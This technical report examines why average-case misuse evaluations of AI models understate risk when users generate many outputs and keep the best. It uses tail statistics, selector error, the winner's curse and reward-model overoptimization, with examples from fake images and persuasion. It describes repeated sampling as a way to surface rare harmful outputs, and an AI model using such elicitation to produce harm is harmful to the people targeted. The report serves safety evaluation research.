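# Why average-case evaluations understate misuse risk when many users select the best outputs

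## What an average-case evaluation measures and what selection changes

A misuse evaluation tests how readily an AI model helps people do harm. Evaluators give the model a set of harmful requests, check its answers and report a summary figure, usually an average, such as the share of answers that were harmful or the mean effect of the answers on people who read them. Anthropic, for example, summarizes part of the safety testing of its model Claude Opus 5 as a rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests. A test that reports the mean over sampled outputs is an average-case evaluation. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, puts the typical number of answers sampled at one to three per request. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that average-case evaluations miss severe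 behaviors that are rare under ordinary prompts.

People who misuse a model don't have to accept its average output. Suppose an evaluator tests whether an image tool can make fake photographs that pass as real by generating 100 images at random and showing them to volunteers, who spot the fakes 75% of the time. But 5,000 people use the same tool, and each makes 30 images and posts only the best one. The 75% detection rate is correct for the images the tool makes but probably too high for the ones other people see.

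A query is one request to a model, in this case a description of the picture. Generation involves chance, so the same query gives a different image each time. The output distribution is the range of answers the model may give to a query, with the probability of each. The judge is the person or program that decides, in an evaluation, whether an output counts as harmful. The per-sample rate is the probability that one sampled output is harmful or usable for the stated misuse. If the judge's standard is "fools nine viewers in ten" and one image in 1,000 meets it, the per-sample rate is 0.001. Those rare images are the tail of the distribution. A selector is a user who picks among images, and best-of-n means generating n outputs and keeping the one that scores highest (here n is 30). The 5,000 users are independent actors as long as they generate and choose without coordinating.

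In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) picked realistic images for an online detection test, then generated new batches from some of the same prompts and showed people every image. In a batch of twelve that Stable Diffusion made from one prompt, viewers recognized the median image as AI-made 59% of the time, the least convincing 83% of the time and the most convincing 42% of the time. A user who kept only the most convincing of the twelve would therefore have fooled most viewers, even though they recognized a typical image more often than not.

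In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) distinguish the distribution of inputs from the distribution of outputs. They observe that existing safety testing mostly searches for inputs that break a model and samples only one or a few outputs for each. Such testing provides little information about the rare outputs that users can find by generating many and selecting the best.

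### Three layers of selection

Selection can start with a single user retrying. Kamali and colleagues describe image generation as inherently iterative, with users refining the prompt and picking among outputs until they have what they want. Refining the prompt also changes the output distribution, so this is more than best-of-n selection. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, arguing that people who share such pictures typically do the same. That is plausible, but Pavão gives no figures for how common the habit is.

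Many users are also each choosing among their own outputs. Even if nobody retried, 5,000 people making one image each would produce 5,000 images, and someone would get an unusually good one by chance. Finally, platforms and audiences choose among what users post by ranking and sharing it.

An example with invented numbers shows how these layers of selection combine. It keeps the per-sample rate of one in 1,000 and assumes for now that no selector ever errs. A user with 30 images has about a 3% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰) of having at least one highly convincing fake, so about 148 of the 5,000 users have one to post. The platform then promotes the 50 most convincing posts.

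| Pool of images | Size | Highly convincing fakes expected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's random sample | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Everything users generate | 150,000 | 150 | 0.1% |
| Everything users post | 5,000 | about 148 | 3% |
| What the platform promotes | 50 | 50 | 100% |

The evaluator's sample has about a 90% chance of containing no such image. Users had already made about 150 of these fakes before anyone chose among the images, and selection only removed the others.

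The bottom row is the least certain, because platforms and audiences may not select for realism. In March 2023, people widely shared fake pictures of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket and of Donald Trump under arrest despite the distorted hands and faces that Kamali and colleagues point out, so they were not selecting for flawless photography.

### Four quantities an evaluator may want

The average is the right tool for calculating the expected number of harmful outputs, which is the per-sample rate multiplied by the number of outputs. At a rate of one in 10,000, a million outputs would include 100 harmful ones on average. Broadwater models each response as a separate trial and warns that real responses may be correlated, which would make the error margins too narrow. Correlation would not change the expected count, however.

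In early 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, applied this method to a random sample of 20,000 images that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had produced between December 29 and January 8. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualized, from which the group estimated a total of about three million among the 4.6 million images Grok produced. The sample also held 101 sexualized images of children, according to press coverage in a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), and the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. With only 101 cases, the sampling error is around 20% either way, but the estimate is still usable.

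This worked because the group sampled real outputs. Before a release there are none to sample, and evaluators tend to write deliberately hard queries, so their averages can overstate how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to fix this at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior with the rates they measured after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. For one model, GPT-5.4, the worst forecast was 21-fold too low, apparently because the test setup differed from the live product. Sample size also limits which failures the method can detect. They note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear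 in a simulation of one million.

For catastrophic misuse, the number that matters is often the chance of at least one harmful output. If each output has the same probability p of being harmful and the outputs are independent, that chance over n outputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. It is easy to confuse with the expected number of harmful outputs, which is np. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk, and approximate the chance of at least one harmful output as np, which is 1. The actual chance is about 63%, because np is close to the chance only when both are small.

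A bigger difficulty is that an average over queries doesn't show how the risk is distributed among them. If one model always answers one in 10,000 harmful queries and never answers the rest, and another answers every harmful query with a probability of one in 10,000 per attempt, both have the same average. But if someone picks a harmful query at random and repeats it 1,000 times, the chance of getting an answer is one in 10,000 with the first model and nearly 10% with the second. Sampling each query once cannot distinguish the models, however many queries the evaluation includes.

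Two image tools can have the same average quality but differ in the quality of their best outputs. Suppose viewers spot fakes from each tool 60% of the time on average. If the detection rates for one tool's images all fall between 58% and 62%, a user who makes 30 images gains almost nothing by choosing the best one. If the other tool's rates range from 30% to 90%, the same user will probably get an image that most viewers accept as real. How fast the best output improves with more attempts depends on the shape of the distribution's tail.

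**The quality of what an audience typically sees** depends on the output distribution, how many outputs each user makes, how well users choose, and what platforms promote. An evaluator can't determine the last three by examining the model. Kamali and colleagues warn that studies that ignore curation can make AI images seem either more or less realistic than they are in real settings. Pavão's participants told real from fake with 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing, but the fakes were hand-picked. Quoting the 54% as a fact about the generator's ordinary output would overstate how good that output is, which is the opposite of the usual worry.

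### Harm that is yes or no, and harm of degree

Some harm is close to binary. Instructions for making a dangerous chemical are either usable or not, and a user who has one usable set gains little from ten more. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this with an indicator that is 1 if an output shows the behavior in question and 0 otherwise. The indicator's average over many samples from one query is that query's per-sample rate, which the paper calls its elicitation probability. A user who selects the best of n outputs gets the behavior if at least one of them scores 1, so the probability of getting it can be calculated as for repeated trials.

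Evaluators partly choose which outputs count as failures. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores each response to a harmful request from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. Broadwater counted any output that the judge did not label safe and coherent as a failure, including gibberish. The per-sample rates from these two studies measure different things, so they are not directly comparable.

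Persuasion is a harm that varies by degree, so no single message counts as "the" success. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* tests whether messages written by a language model shift people's attitudes and reports the size of the effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools many such results to compare language models with human writers, using Hedges' g, the difference between two group means in units of their standard deviation. The best of 100 messages will usually beat the best of ten, at least slightly, but estimating the gap requires the spread of effects across messages and the shape of its upper end, which a pooled mean doesn't provide. Reach also matters more for persuasion, because a campaign can send its one best message to a million people.

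### The claim, and two ways it could fail

This report tests the claim that an average-case evaluation understates population-level risk when many independent actors each generate several outputs and keep the best. Population-level risk is the total harm expected from all users over a stated period. The claim adds information only about quantities that the average does not already determine, and even for those it could be wrong, or true but unimportant.

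Selection adds little when outputs hardly vary. If 30 attempts give 30 near-copies, the best is barely better than the rest. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) presents evidence of such similarity, even across models. In its tests, 25 language models each answered open-ended queries 50 times, and the 50 most similar answers to a query came on average from about eight different models. Users of different models would then be choosing from similar outputs.

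Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the extent of this. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and found that 80.5% compared time to a river, followed by a long tail in which 23 comparisons each appeared in fewer than seven responses. But much of that tail came from five models that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. Among the 617 responses that chose one, the river's share rose to 85.1%. The responses were therefore concentrated, with a thin tail of alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, and a determined user can do that.

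These figures measure how similar the outputs are, but selection depends on how much they differ in quality. Two river metaphors can differ a good deal in how well they are written. Kamali and colleagues generated twelve images of the same subject from a single prompt, and viewers recognized them as AI-generated between 42% and 83% of the time, depending on the image. The spread looks narrower in persuasion. Hewitt, Broockman and Coppock analyzed a complete archive of advertising experiments and found "small but meaningful variation" in how much political advertisements persuade.

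The claim also fails if selectors cannot tell good outputs from bad, because choosing one of 30 outputs is then a random draw. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) compared the intuitions of campaign professionals and laypeople about 172 political messages. Both groups did barely better than chance, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*. Liking a message is also a poor guide to whether it persuades. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* cites earlier research in which better-liked messages did not necessarily change attitudes.

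This objection is much stronger for persuasion than for fake photographs, where the user sees the same picture the audience will see. It also applies to choosing messages by intuition, and campaigns can run experiments instead. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing helps campaigns find the advertisements that work, and that the gains go mainly to campaigns with enough money to show those advertisements widely. If the same holds for AI-written messages, selection adds a good deal to what a few well-funded operations can do with them but little to what thousands of ordinary users can do.

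## How the best of many outputs grows with their number

To calculate what a user gains by choosing among outputs, we score each output by how well it serves the user's purpose, such as the percentage of viewers an image fools. We assume for now that outputs are independent and that the user always picks the one with the highest score. The next section covers users who pick wrongly.

Let F(x) be the probability that a single output scores x or less. The best of n outputs scores x or less only if all n do, which has probability F(x)ⁿ if the outputs are independent. If every output scores either 0 (unusable) or 1 (usable), this reduces to the earlier formula for repeated attempts.

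For any model and any continuous score, the best of n outputs scores higher, on average, than a fraction n/(n + 1) of the model's possible outputs. The best of 30 therefore beats about 97% of them on average. Models differ, however, in how much better a 97th-percentile output is than an ordinary one.

Each extra output also adds less than the one before. The expected gain from adding one output to n is the area under the curve F(x)ⁿ(1 − F(x)), which can only shrink as n rises because F(x) is never more than 1. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) treats this as a tradeoff between a higher expected score and the resources needed to generate more outputs.

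### Three kinds of tail

How quickly the gains shrink depends on the upper tail of the scores. Extreme value theory describes the largest values in large samples, and its central result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. The largest of n draws, Mₙ, usually keeps rising with n, so the theorem uses a rescaled version, (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ, where bₙ tracks the typical size of the maximum and the positive number aₙ tracks how much it varies. If some choice of aₙ and bₙ makes the rescaled maximum approach a fixed distribution with more than one possible value as n grows, that distribution must be a Gumbel, a Fréchet or a Weibull. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply the theorem to best-of-n and match each limit to a kind of tail.

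Light tails, such as those of the normal distribution (the bell curve), lead to the Gumbel limit, exp(−e^(−x)). Power-law tails lead to the Fréchet limit, exp(−x^(−α)) for positive x. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, where the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−α). A lower α, called the tail index, means a heavier tail. Scores with a ceiling, such as percentages, typically lead to the Weibull limit, exp(−(−x)^α) for negative x, because the maximum can only close the remaining gap to the ceiling.

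The table gives the expected maximum for a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a Pareto distribution with index 2 and minimum 1, and a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

| Number of outputs | Normal | Pareto, index 2 | Even spread, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.7 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 17.7 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 177 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1,772 | 0.999999 |

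With normal scores, going from 10,000 outputs to a million raises the expected best by only about one standard deviation. With the Pareto tail, the expected best grows as the square root of n, so the same hundredfold increase multiplies it by ten. With evenly spread scores, the expected best is so close to the ceiling after 100 outputs that further attempts add almost nothing.

Distributions with the same limit can have very different maxima. The normal, exponential and lognormal distributions all have a Gumbel limit, but the typical best of a million draws is about 4.8 for a standard normal distribution, 14 for an exponential distribution with mean 1, and 125 for a lognormal distribution whose typical single draw is 1.

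Some harm scores have none of these limits. On a stepped scale like the one Angell and colleagues used, the maximum can't rise once one output gets the top score, so the useful quantity is the probability of a top score.

### Two models compared

Suppose outputs from model A score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 5, and outputs from model B score 45 with a standard deviation of 10, both normally distributed. An average-case evaluation would rate A as more dangerous. This is correct for someone who takes the first output, because a single output from A scores higher than one from B about 67% of the time. The expected best of n outputs is the mean plus the standard deviation times the value in the normal column above.

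| Number of outputs | Expected best, A | Expected best, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 3 | 54.2 | 53.5 |
| 4 | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| 100 | 62.5 | 70.1 |
| 10,000 | 69.3 | 83.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 74.3 | 93.6 |

B overtakes A at four outputs, which is few enough for an ordinary user to generate. Suppose an output must score above 80 to be useful for a particular misuse. That threshold is 3.5 standard deviations above B's mean, so about 233 of B's outputs in a million pass. It is six standard deviations above A's mean, so the expected number in a million is about 0.001. B therefore produces over 200,000 times as many usable outputs as A, despite its lower average.

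An evaluator who draws 100 outputs from each model would clearly see the five-point difference in averages. But the chance that any of the 100 outputs from B scores above 80 is only about 2%, so the evaluator would probably see no sign of the more important difference, which is how often each model scores above 80. Reporting the standard deviations would reveal it.

A lower mean with a wider spread is common in practice. Yano and colleagues compared the scores that reward models (models trained to rate answers) gave to correct and incorrect answers. In about 71% of the cases they tallied, the incorrect answers' scores had a lower mean but a wider spread.

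### Estimating a tail from the highest scores

A theorem about maxima is awkward to apply directly, because each batch of outputs yields only one maximum. The peaks-over-threshold approach makes better use of the data by fitting a curve to every score above some high threshold. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, sets out the method for language model evaluations. As the threshold rises, the amount y by which scores exceed it comes to follow a generalized Pareto distribution, under broad conditions:

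P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ, the tail index on this scale, sets the shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), the exponential distribution. A positive ξ means a power-law tail and a Fréchet limit, zero means a Gumbel limit, and a negative ξ means a Weibull limit, with a ceiling σ/|ξ| above the threshold. The Pareto distribution in the table above has ξ = 0.5, and the evenly spread score has ξ = −1.

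An evaluator extrapolates by multiplying the share of outputs above the threshold by the formula's value. If 5% of outputs score above 60, and the amounts by which they exceed 60 are exponentially distributed with a mean of 5, the chance that an output scores above 80 is 0.05 × e^(−4), or about 0.0009. The method is attractive because an evaluator can get that number from a few hundred outputs even if none of them scores 80, but its weakness is that the estimate then depends on the formula holding beyond the observed scores.

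The shape parameter ξ is hard to estimate precisely. Its standard error is roughly (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of scores above the threshold, so with 100 such scores and ξ near zero, the standard error is about 0.1. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models requires at least 1,570 scores above the threshold for each model. With the threshold at the top 5%, that requires about 31,400 outputs per model.

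### What measured scores look like

Li, Qian and Mou (2026) provide the most direct evidence on real tails in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They took partial answers to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, had a small Llama model complete each one 5,000 times, and scored the completions with a reward model. The overall distributions were often lopsided, but the top 20% of scores closely followed the upper part of a normal curve (a truncated Gaussian). In two cases they examined in detail, the fit to the top 20% had an R² of 0.996 and 0.999, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.985 and 0.971 for a normal curve fitted to all the scores. Nine more cases looked similar when plotted.

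These R² values are weaker evidence of a good fit than they seem. They compare sorted scores with the sorted values the curve predicts, and two rising sequences nearly always correlate strongly. Even the fits to whole distributions, which Li and colleagues regard as visibly imperfect, scored above 0.97. The sample is also too small to show whether the curve still holds at one in 100,000, since 5,000 completions contain only about five from the top 0.1%.

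Li and colleagues use the pattern to predict the best of many outputs from a few. Their method takes the top tenth of a small sample, calculates the mean and variance of those scores, and infers the normal distribution that would have produced them. The predicted best of N is that distribution's mean plus its standard deviation times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. They prove that if the tail is normal, the error is at most on the order of √(log N / m) for a sample of size m, plus a term that vanishes quickly as N grows. Extrapolating to a million outputs instead of a thousand therefore raises this bound by only about 40%, but this result depends entirely on the assumption of a normal tail.

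They tested the predictions indirectly. They generated several openings for an answer, predicted which would give the best result if completed many times, and used the rest of the budget to complete that one. With a budget of 500 answers per problem, choosing openings by predicted maximum gave a total reward of 91.2 over the 30 problems, compared with 61.5 when choosing by average score. This is good evidence that the upper tail contains information that the average lacks, but weaker evidence that the predicted maxima were accurate, because choosing well only requires ranking the openings roughly correctly. At that budget, the standard settings allow 50 trial completions per opening, so each prediction would rest on about five scores.

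Zhou's results on toxic text also suggest light tails, but Zhou first had to correct a serious error. Zhou had four open models each continue 30,000 sentence openings and scored the results with Detoxify, a program that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. Fitting the top 5% of these probabilities gave ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean an extremely heavy tail and is impossible for a score that can't exceed 1. For one model, Mistral-Nemo, ξ changed from 1.21 to −1.01 when the threshold moved from the top 5% to the top 1%, because so many of its highest scores were crowded just below 1. Zhou then converted each probability s to log(s/(1 − s)), which stretches out the scores near the ceiling, and refitted the top 1%. This gave ξ between −0.18 and 0, and the fit passed a standard test for all four models.

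The conversion changed only the spacing between scores, not the texts or which one ranked as most toxic, yet it turned an apparently heavy tail into a light one. So the shape of a tail is informative about harm only if equal steps on the scale correspond to roughly equal steps in harm, and nobody has shown this for toxicity probabilities or reward scores. Zhou also used one continuation per opening, so these tails mix differences between openings with the chance variation that a user exploits by retrying.

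Even when scores have a ceiling, the expected best score can keep rising over thousands of outputs. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) rescaled reward scores to run from 0 to 1 and modeled the chance of scoring within u of the ceiling as u^(1/κ). If κ is 1, scores are evenly spread and the expected best of 100 is 0.99. If κ is 0.1, high scores are rare, and the expected best rises from 0.09 for one output to 0.40 for 100 and 0.62 for 10,000. Hsu and colleagues estimated κ for 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses to each, and found that it varied widely. An estimate averaged over prompts could therefore be badly wrong for a particular user's prompt. They also warn that the estimates can be very noisy with fewer than 50 responses.

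Yano and colleagues fitted several standard curves to the complete distributions of scores, using 10,000 responses per problem. For one reward model's scores of correct answers to mathematics problems, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in 47% of cases, and a skewed version of Student's t-distribution passed in 81%. The two curves can look alike over most of their range, but a t-distribution has power-law tails, so an analyst who chose the curve with the higher pass rate would predict much faster growth in the maximum. These tests mainly reflect the bulk of the scores, so they don't contradict Li and colleagues' finding about the top 20%.

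Together, these studies make a light tail the better starting assumption for this kind of score. They cover mathematics answers, replies to general instructions and toxic text, but none measured how convincing a fake photograph is or how useful dangerous instructions would be.

### When outputs resemble one another

So far every output has been an independent draw. Suppose instead that the scores of any two outputs have a correlation of ρ. A simple model splits each score, measured in standard deviations from the mean, into a part that all the outputs share and a part of its own:

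score = √ρ × (shared part) + √(1 − ρ) × (own part)

Selection can't change the part of the score that all the outputs share, so the user gains only from the part that differs between them. The expected gain from selection is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent outputs. With normal scores and a correlation of ρ = 0.2, selecting from 100 outputs gives about the same expected gain as selecting from 50 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent number is about 16, and with a correlation of 0.9, it is fewer than three.

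When a user sends the same query repeatedly in separate conversations, the model samples each output afresh, so the outputs are independent, as F(x)ⁿ requires. Outputs from the same query are correlated when an evaluator measures the spread of scores over many queries, because some queries produce better outputs than others. If half of the variance lies between queries, this correlation, ρ, is 0.5, and a user who retries a single query can exploit only about 71% of the standard deviation that the evaluator measured. Applying the full standard deviation to that user would overstate the gain from retrying. A population of users who try many queries can also exploit the differences between queries.

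Similarity between models works the same way. If their outputs are similar in quality as well as content, a user who switches to another model gets fewer independent draws than outputs. The similarity figures from *Artificial Hivemind* and Schaeffer and colleagues cover only content, so they don't give a value for ρ.

Experiments by Li and colleagues give better evidence of shared quality within a single model. They treated the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer as its opening. With 1,000 answers per problem, concentrating on a promising opening gave the small Llama model a total reward of 120.2, while ordinary best-of-n gave 92.9. That advantage could arise only if some openings reliably led to better results than others, so answers with the same opening are correlated. A user who builds on a good start can therefore do better than one who draws complete outputs independently,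 which means F(x)ⁿ is not an upper limit on what a persistent user can achieve.

Correlation doesn't change the expected number of outputs above a threshold, but it bunches them together. In the extreme case, a million outputs from model B are all copies of one draw. The expected number above 80 is still 233, but now there is about a one in 4,300 chance that all million score above 80, and otherwise none do. If a single usable output is enough to cause the harm, such bunching greatly lowers the risk. If each usable output does separate harm, it only makes the total harm more variable.

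### Slow convergence and the choice of tail

The maximum of normal draws approaches its Gumbel limit very slowly. A common shortcut for the expected maximum, √(2 ln n), is 39% too high at n = 10, 21% too high at 100 and still 8% too high at a million. Yano and colleagues use it to derive a simple formula for the number of outputs at which a distribution with a lower mean and a wider spread catches up:

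n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

The formula gives a crossover of 1.6 for models A and B, but the actual crossover is at 4. The formula is meant only as a rough scale. Adding the standard correction terms brings the estimate of the expected maximum to within about 2% of the true value at n = 100.

Probabilities of rare events are harder to correct. One example is the probability that the best output comes from A when users draw n outputs from each of A and B, with n large. Yano and colleagues derive this probability both with and without the Gumbel approximation. For these two models, it falls roughly as 1/n² under the approximation but roughly as 1/n³ in the exact calculation. The error arises because the approximation is good near the middle of the distribution of the maximum and poor far from it.

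Choosing the wrong shape for the tail can cause larger errors than any of this. If an evaluator draws 2,000 outputs from model B, fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the top 100, and gets the threshold (61.4) and the average excess over it (4.2) exactly right, only the shape parameter ξ is in doubt. With 100 scores, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so estimates between −0.2 and 0.2 would all be unremarkable if the true value were zero.

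| Tail used to extrapolate | Outputs above 80, per million | Outputs above 100, per million |
|---|---|---|
| ξ = −0.2 | 59 | 0 |
| ξ = 0 | 590 | 5 |
| ξ = 0.2 | 1,200 | 127 |
| Model B's actual distribution | 233 | 0.02 |

The estimates for a score of 80 differ by a factor of 20, and those for 100 range from impossible to routine. Even ξ = 0, the correct value in the limit, overstates the number of outputs above 80 by a factor of 2.5 and the number above 100 by a factor of more than 200. At the threshold for the top 5 percent of scores, a normal distribution still thins out noticeably faster than an exponential one. A shape of about −0.13 matches the normal distribution better there and gives about 200 outputs above 80, but it implies that no output can score more than 97. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, covered in a later section, also extrapolates from a Gumbel-type tail,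 so the same question applies to it.

More data would narrow the range, as Zhou found by accident. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fits passed their statistical test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. Zhou also compared pairs of models at five different thresholds. One pair appeared to have different tails at one threshold but not at the neighboring ones, so an evaluator who had tried only that threshold would have reported a difference.

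Careful fitting doesn't help if the sample misses the outputs that matter. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) model reward scores as a mixture of several normal distributions, a pattern they also observed in their data. In their approximation, one component comes to dominate the maximum. If that component makes up a share w of all outputs, n outputs include only about w × n draws from it.

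A model that usually refuses harmful requests could easily have such a mixture. Suppose that 99% of its outputs are refusals, scoring 20 on average with a standard deviation of 5, and 1% are real answers, scoring 60 on average with a standard deviation of 10. The overall average is 20.4. An evaluator who draws 50 outputs has about a 60% chance of seeing only refusals. If the evaluator then fits a normal distribution to those refusals, they will predict that the best of 10,000 outputs will score about 39. But 10,000 outputs contain about 100 real answers, the best of which will score about 85.

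## What changes when the selector makes mistakes

In the last example, the best of 10,000 outputs scored about 85, but a user benefits from it only if they pick it out. Real users rank outputs by something they can observe, such as their own impression, the number of clicks or a reward model's score, and that ranking is partly wrong.

Let r be the correlation between the selector's score and an output's true effect, across outputs for the same query. If the two are jointly normal, the true effect splits into a part that moves with the selector's score and a part that doesn't:

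true effect = mean + σ × (r × Z + √(1 − r²) × W)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true effect, Z is the selector's score in standard deviations from its mean, and W is a standard normal variable independent of Z. Keeping the highest-scoring output raises the expected Z from zero to the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The expected W stays at zero because the selection doesn't depend on it. The expected gain is therefore r times σ times the expected maximum. That maximum is 1.87 for 20 outputs and 3.24 for 1,000.

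| Correlation r | Gain from 20 outputs | Gain from 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 σ | 3.24 σ |
| 0.5 | 0.93 σ | 1.62 σ |
| 0.1 | 0.19 σ | 0.32 σ |

A user with r = 0.5 who generates 1,000 outputs does about as well as a perfect selector with 12 outputs. With r = 0.1, a user who generates 1,000 outputs gains less than the 0.56 σ a perfect selector gains by picking the better of two.

Selection errors also change which model is more dangerous. Model B from the previous section, with its lower average and wider spread, overtook model A at four outputs. With r = 0.5 it needs 28 outputs, and with r = 0.1 it needs more than 10²². For users who select with r = 0.1, an average-case evaluation ranks the two models correctly.

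A selector that makes mistakes is especially likely to miss rare outputs. A perfect selector with 1,000 outputs from model B has about a 21% chance of getting one that scores above 80. With r = 0.5, the chance is under 2%, which is still far higher than the 0.02% chance from a single random output.

### The winner's curse

A noisy score also makes users overestimate the quality of the outputs they select. Suppose the score is the true effect plus independent noise, both normal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the expected true effect for any score. Its distance above average is the score's distance above average multiplied by r², the share of the score's variance that comes from the true effect. With r = 0.5, an output that scores eight points above average has an expected true effect only two points above average.

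When a selector picks the output that scores highest on a noisy test, that score usually overstates how good the output is. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. For example, suppose a campaign tests 100 messages whose true effects have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and each test has a standard error of two points. On average, the winner will appear about 5.6 points better than the average message, but its true advantage will be about 1.1 points. An evaluator who reported the winner's score from that same test would overstate its advantage fivefold. Measuring the best output this way can therefore overstate risk, even where an average understates it.

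The remedy is to test the winner again on new people. Errors in the new test are independent of the choice, so the expected result is the true 1.1 points. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares ways of doing this with only one sample. One is to pick the winner with half of the data and evaluate it with the other half. Cross-fitting repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two results. In the paper's simulations, cross-fitting was the best way to remove bias from the winner's estimate unless the options differed greatly, in which case the uncorrected estimate did best. Such corrections make the estimate more variable.

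Retesting doesn't improve the choice. Berman and colleagues found that using all the data to pick the winner usually minimized the loss from picking the wrong option. To choose better, the campaign needs more precise tests. Testing each message on four times as many people would raise the winner's true advantage from 1.1 to about 1.8 points. With the original tests, the campaign would need about 16,000 messages to reach the same advantage.

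The second measurement also has to use real outcomes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example where a fitted model's estimates of improvement can be inflated without limit, even though the model is accurate and the analyst splits the sample.

### When more outputs make the choice worse

As long as r is positive, the correction above implies that more outputs never hurt. Gao and colleagues found that they can. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment and trained models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate it. When they picked the best of n outputs by an imitator's score, the larger model's score first rose with n and then fell. They described the gain by

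gain = d × (α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

with α and β depending on the imitator. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. It implies a slow decline. If the gain peaks at 100 outputs, it doesn't return to zero until about five million, which is far outside the tested range.

The October 2026 analysis by Yano and colleagues shows how such a decline can arise. If a share p of outputs is good, a batch of n contains about np good outputs and n(1 − p) bad ones. The selector gets a good output only if the highest score among the good outputs beats the highest score among the bad ones. If scores are normally distributed, the group with the wider spread eventually has the higher top score as n grows, even if its mean is lower, just as model B overtook model A. If that group is the bad one, increasing n at first raises the chance of getting a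 good output, then lowers it toward zero.

The turning point is roughly where the two top scores are equal, so the crossover formula from the previous section estimates it. For one reward model on grade-school math problems, Yano and colleagues report a mean score of −2.8 and a variance of 0.49 for correct answers, and a mean of −4 and a variance of 1.4 for incorrect ones. The standard deviations are 0.70 and 1.18, so the formula puts the crossover at about 22 answers. Using exact expected maxima instead of the √(2 ln n) approximation raises it to about 93 answers of each kind. These figures summarize many problems, so the crossover for any single problem could be quite different.

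The formula also leaves out p, which matters when usable outputs are rare. Suppose one output in 1,000 is usable, and a scoring model gives usable outputs scores two standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread as the rest. The model would rank a usable output above an unusable one 92% of the time. A batch of 10,000 would contain ten usable outputs on average, and almost certainly at least one. But the top-scoring output would be usable only about 30% of the time, because there are so many unusable outputs that one of them usually scores highest. That is about 300 times better than a random pick, but far below the chance that the batch contains a usable output.

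Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. The dangerous pattern was common, as the previous section noted, but generating more answers usually helped overall. With one of the reward models, accuracy rose from 32.6% at 32 answers to 37.3% at 8,192. On the problems where selection backfired, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. Some decline on those problems is inevitable because they were chosen for showing one. The overall figure is a better guide to the accuracy a user gets across many problems.

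Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use "reward hacking" to mean a fall in true quality while the selector's score keeps rising. They argue that true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so a user with a small sample of true ratings can find the best n. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general, because true quality can change direction twice if the relation between an output's score rank and its true quality does. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that true quality can change direction no more often, as n grows, than that relation does.

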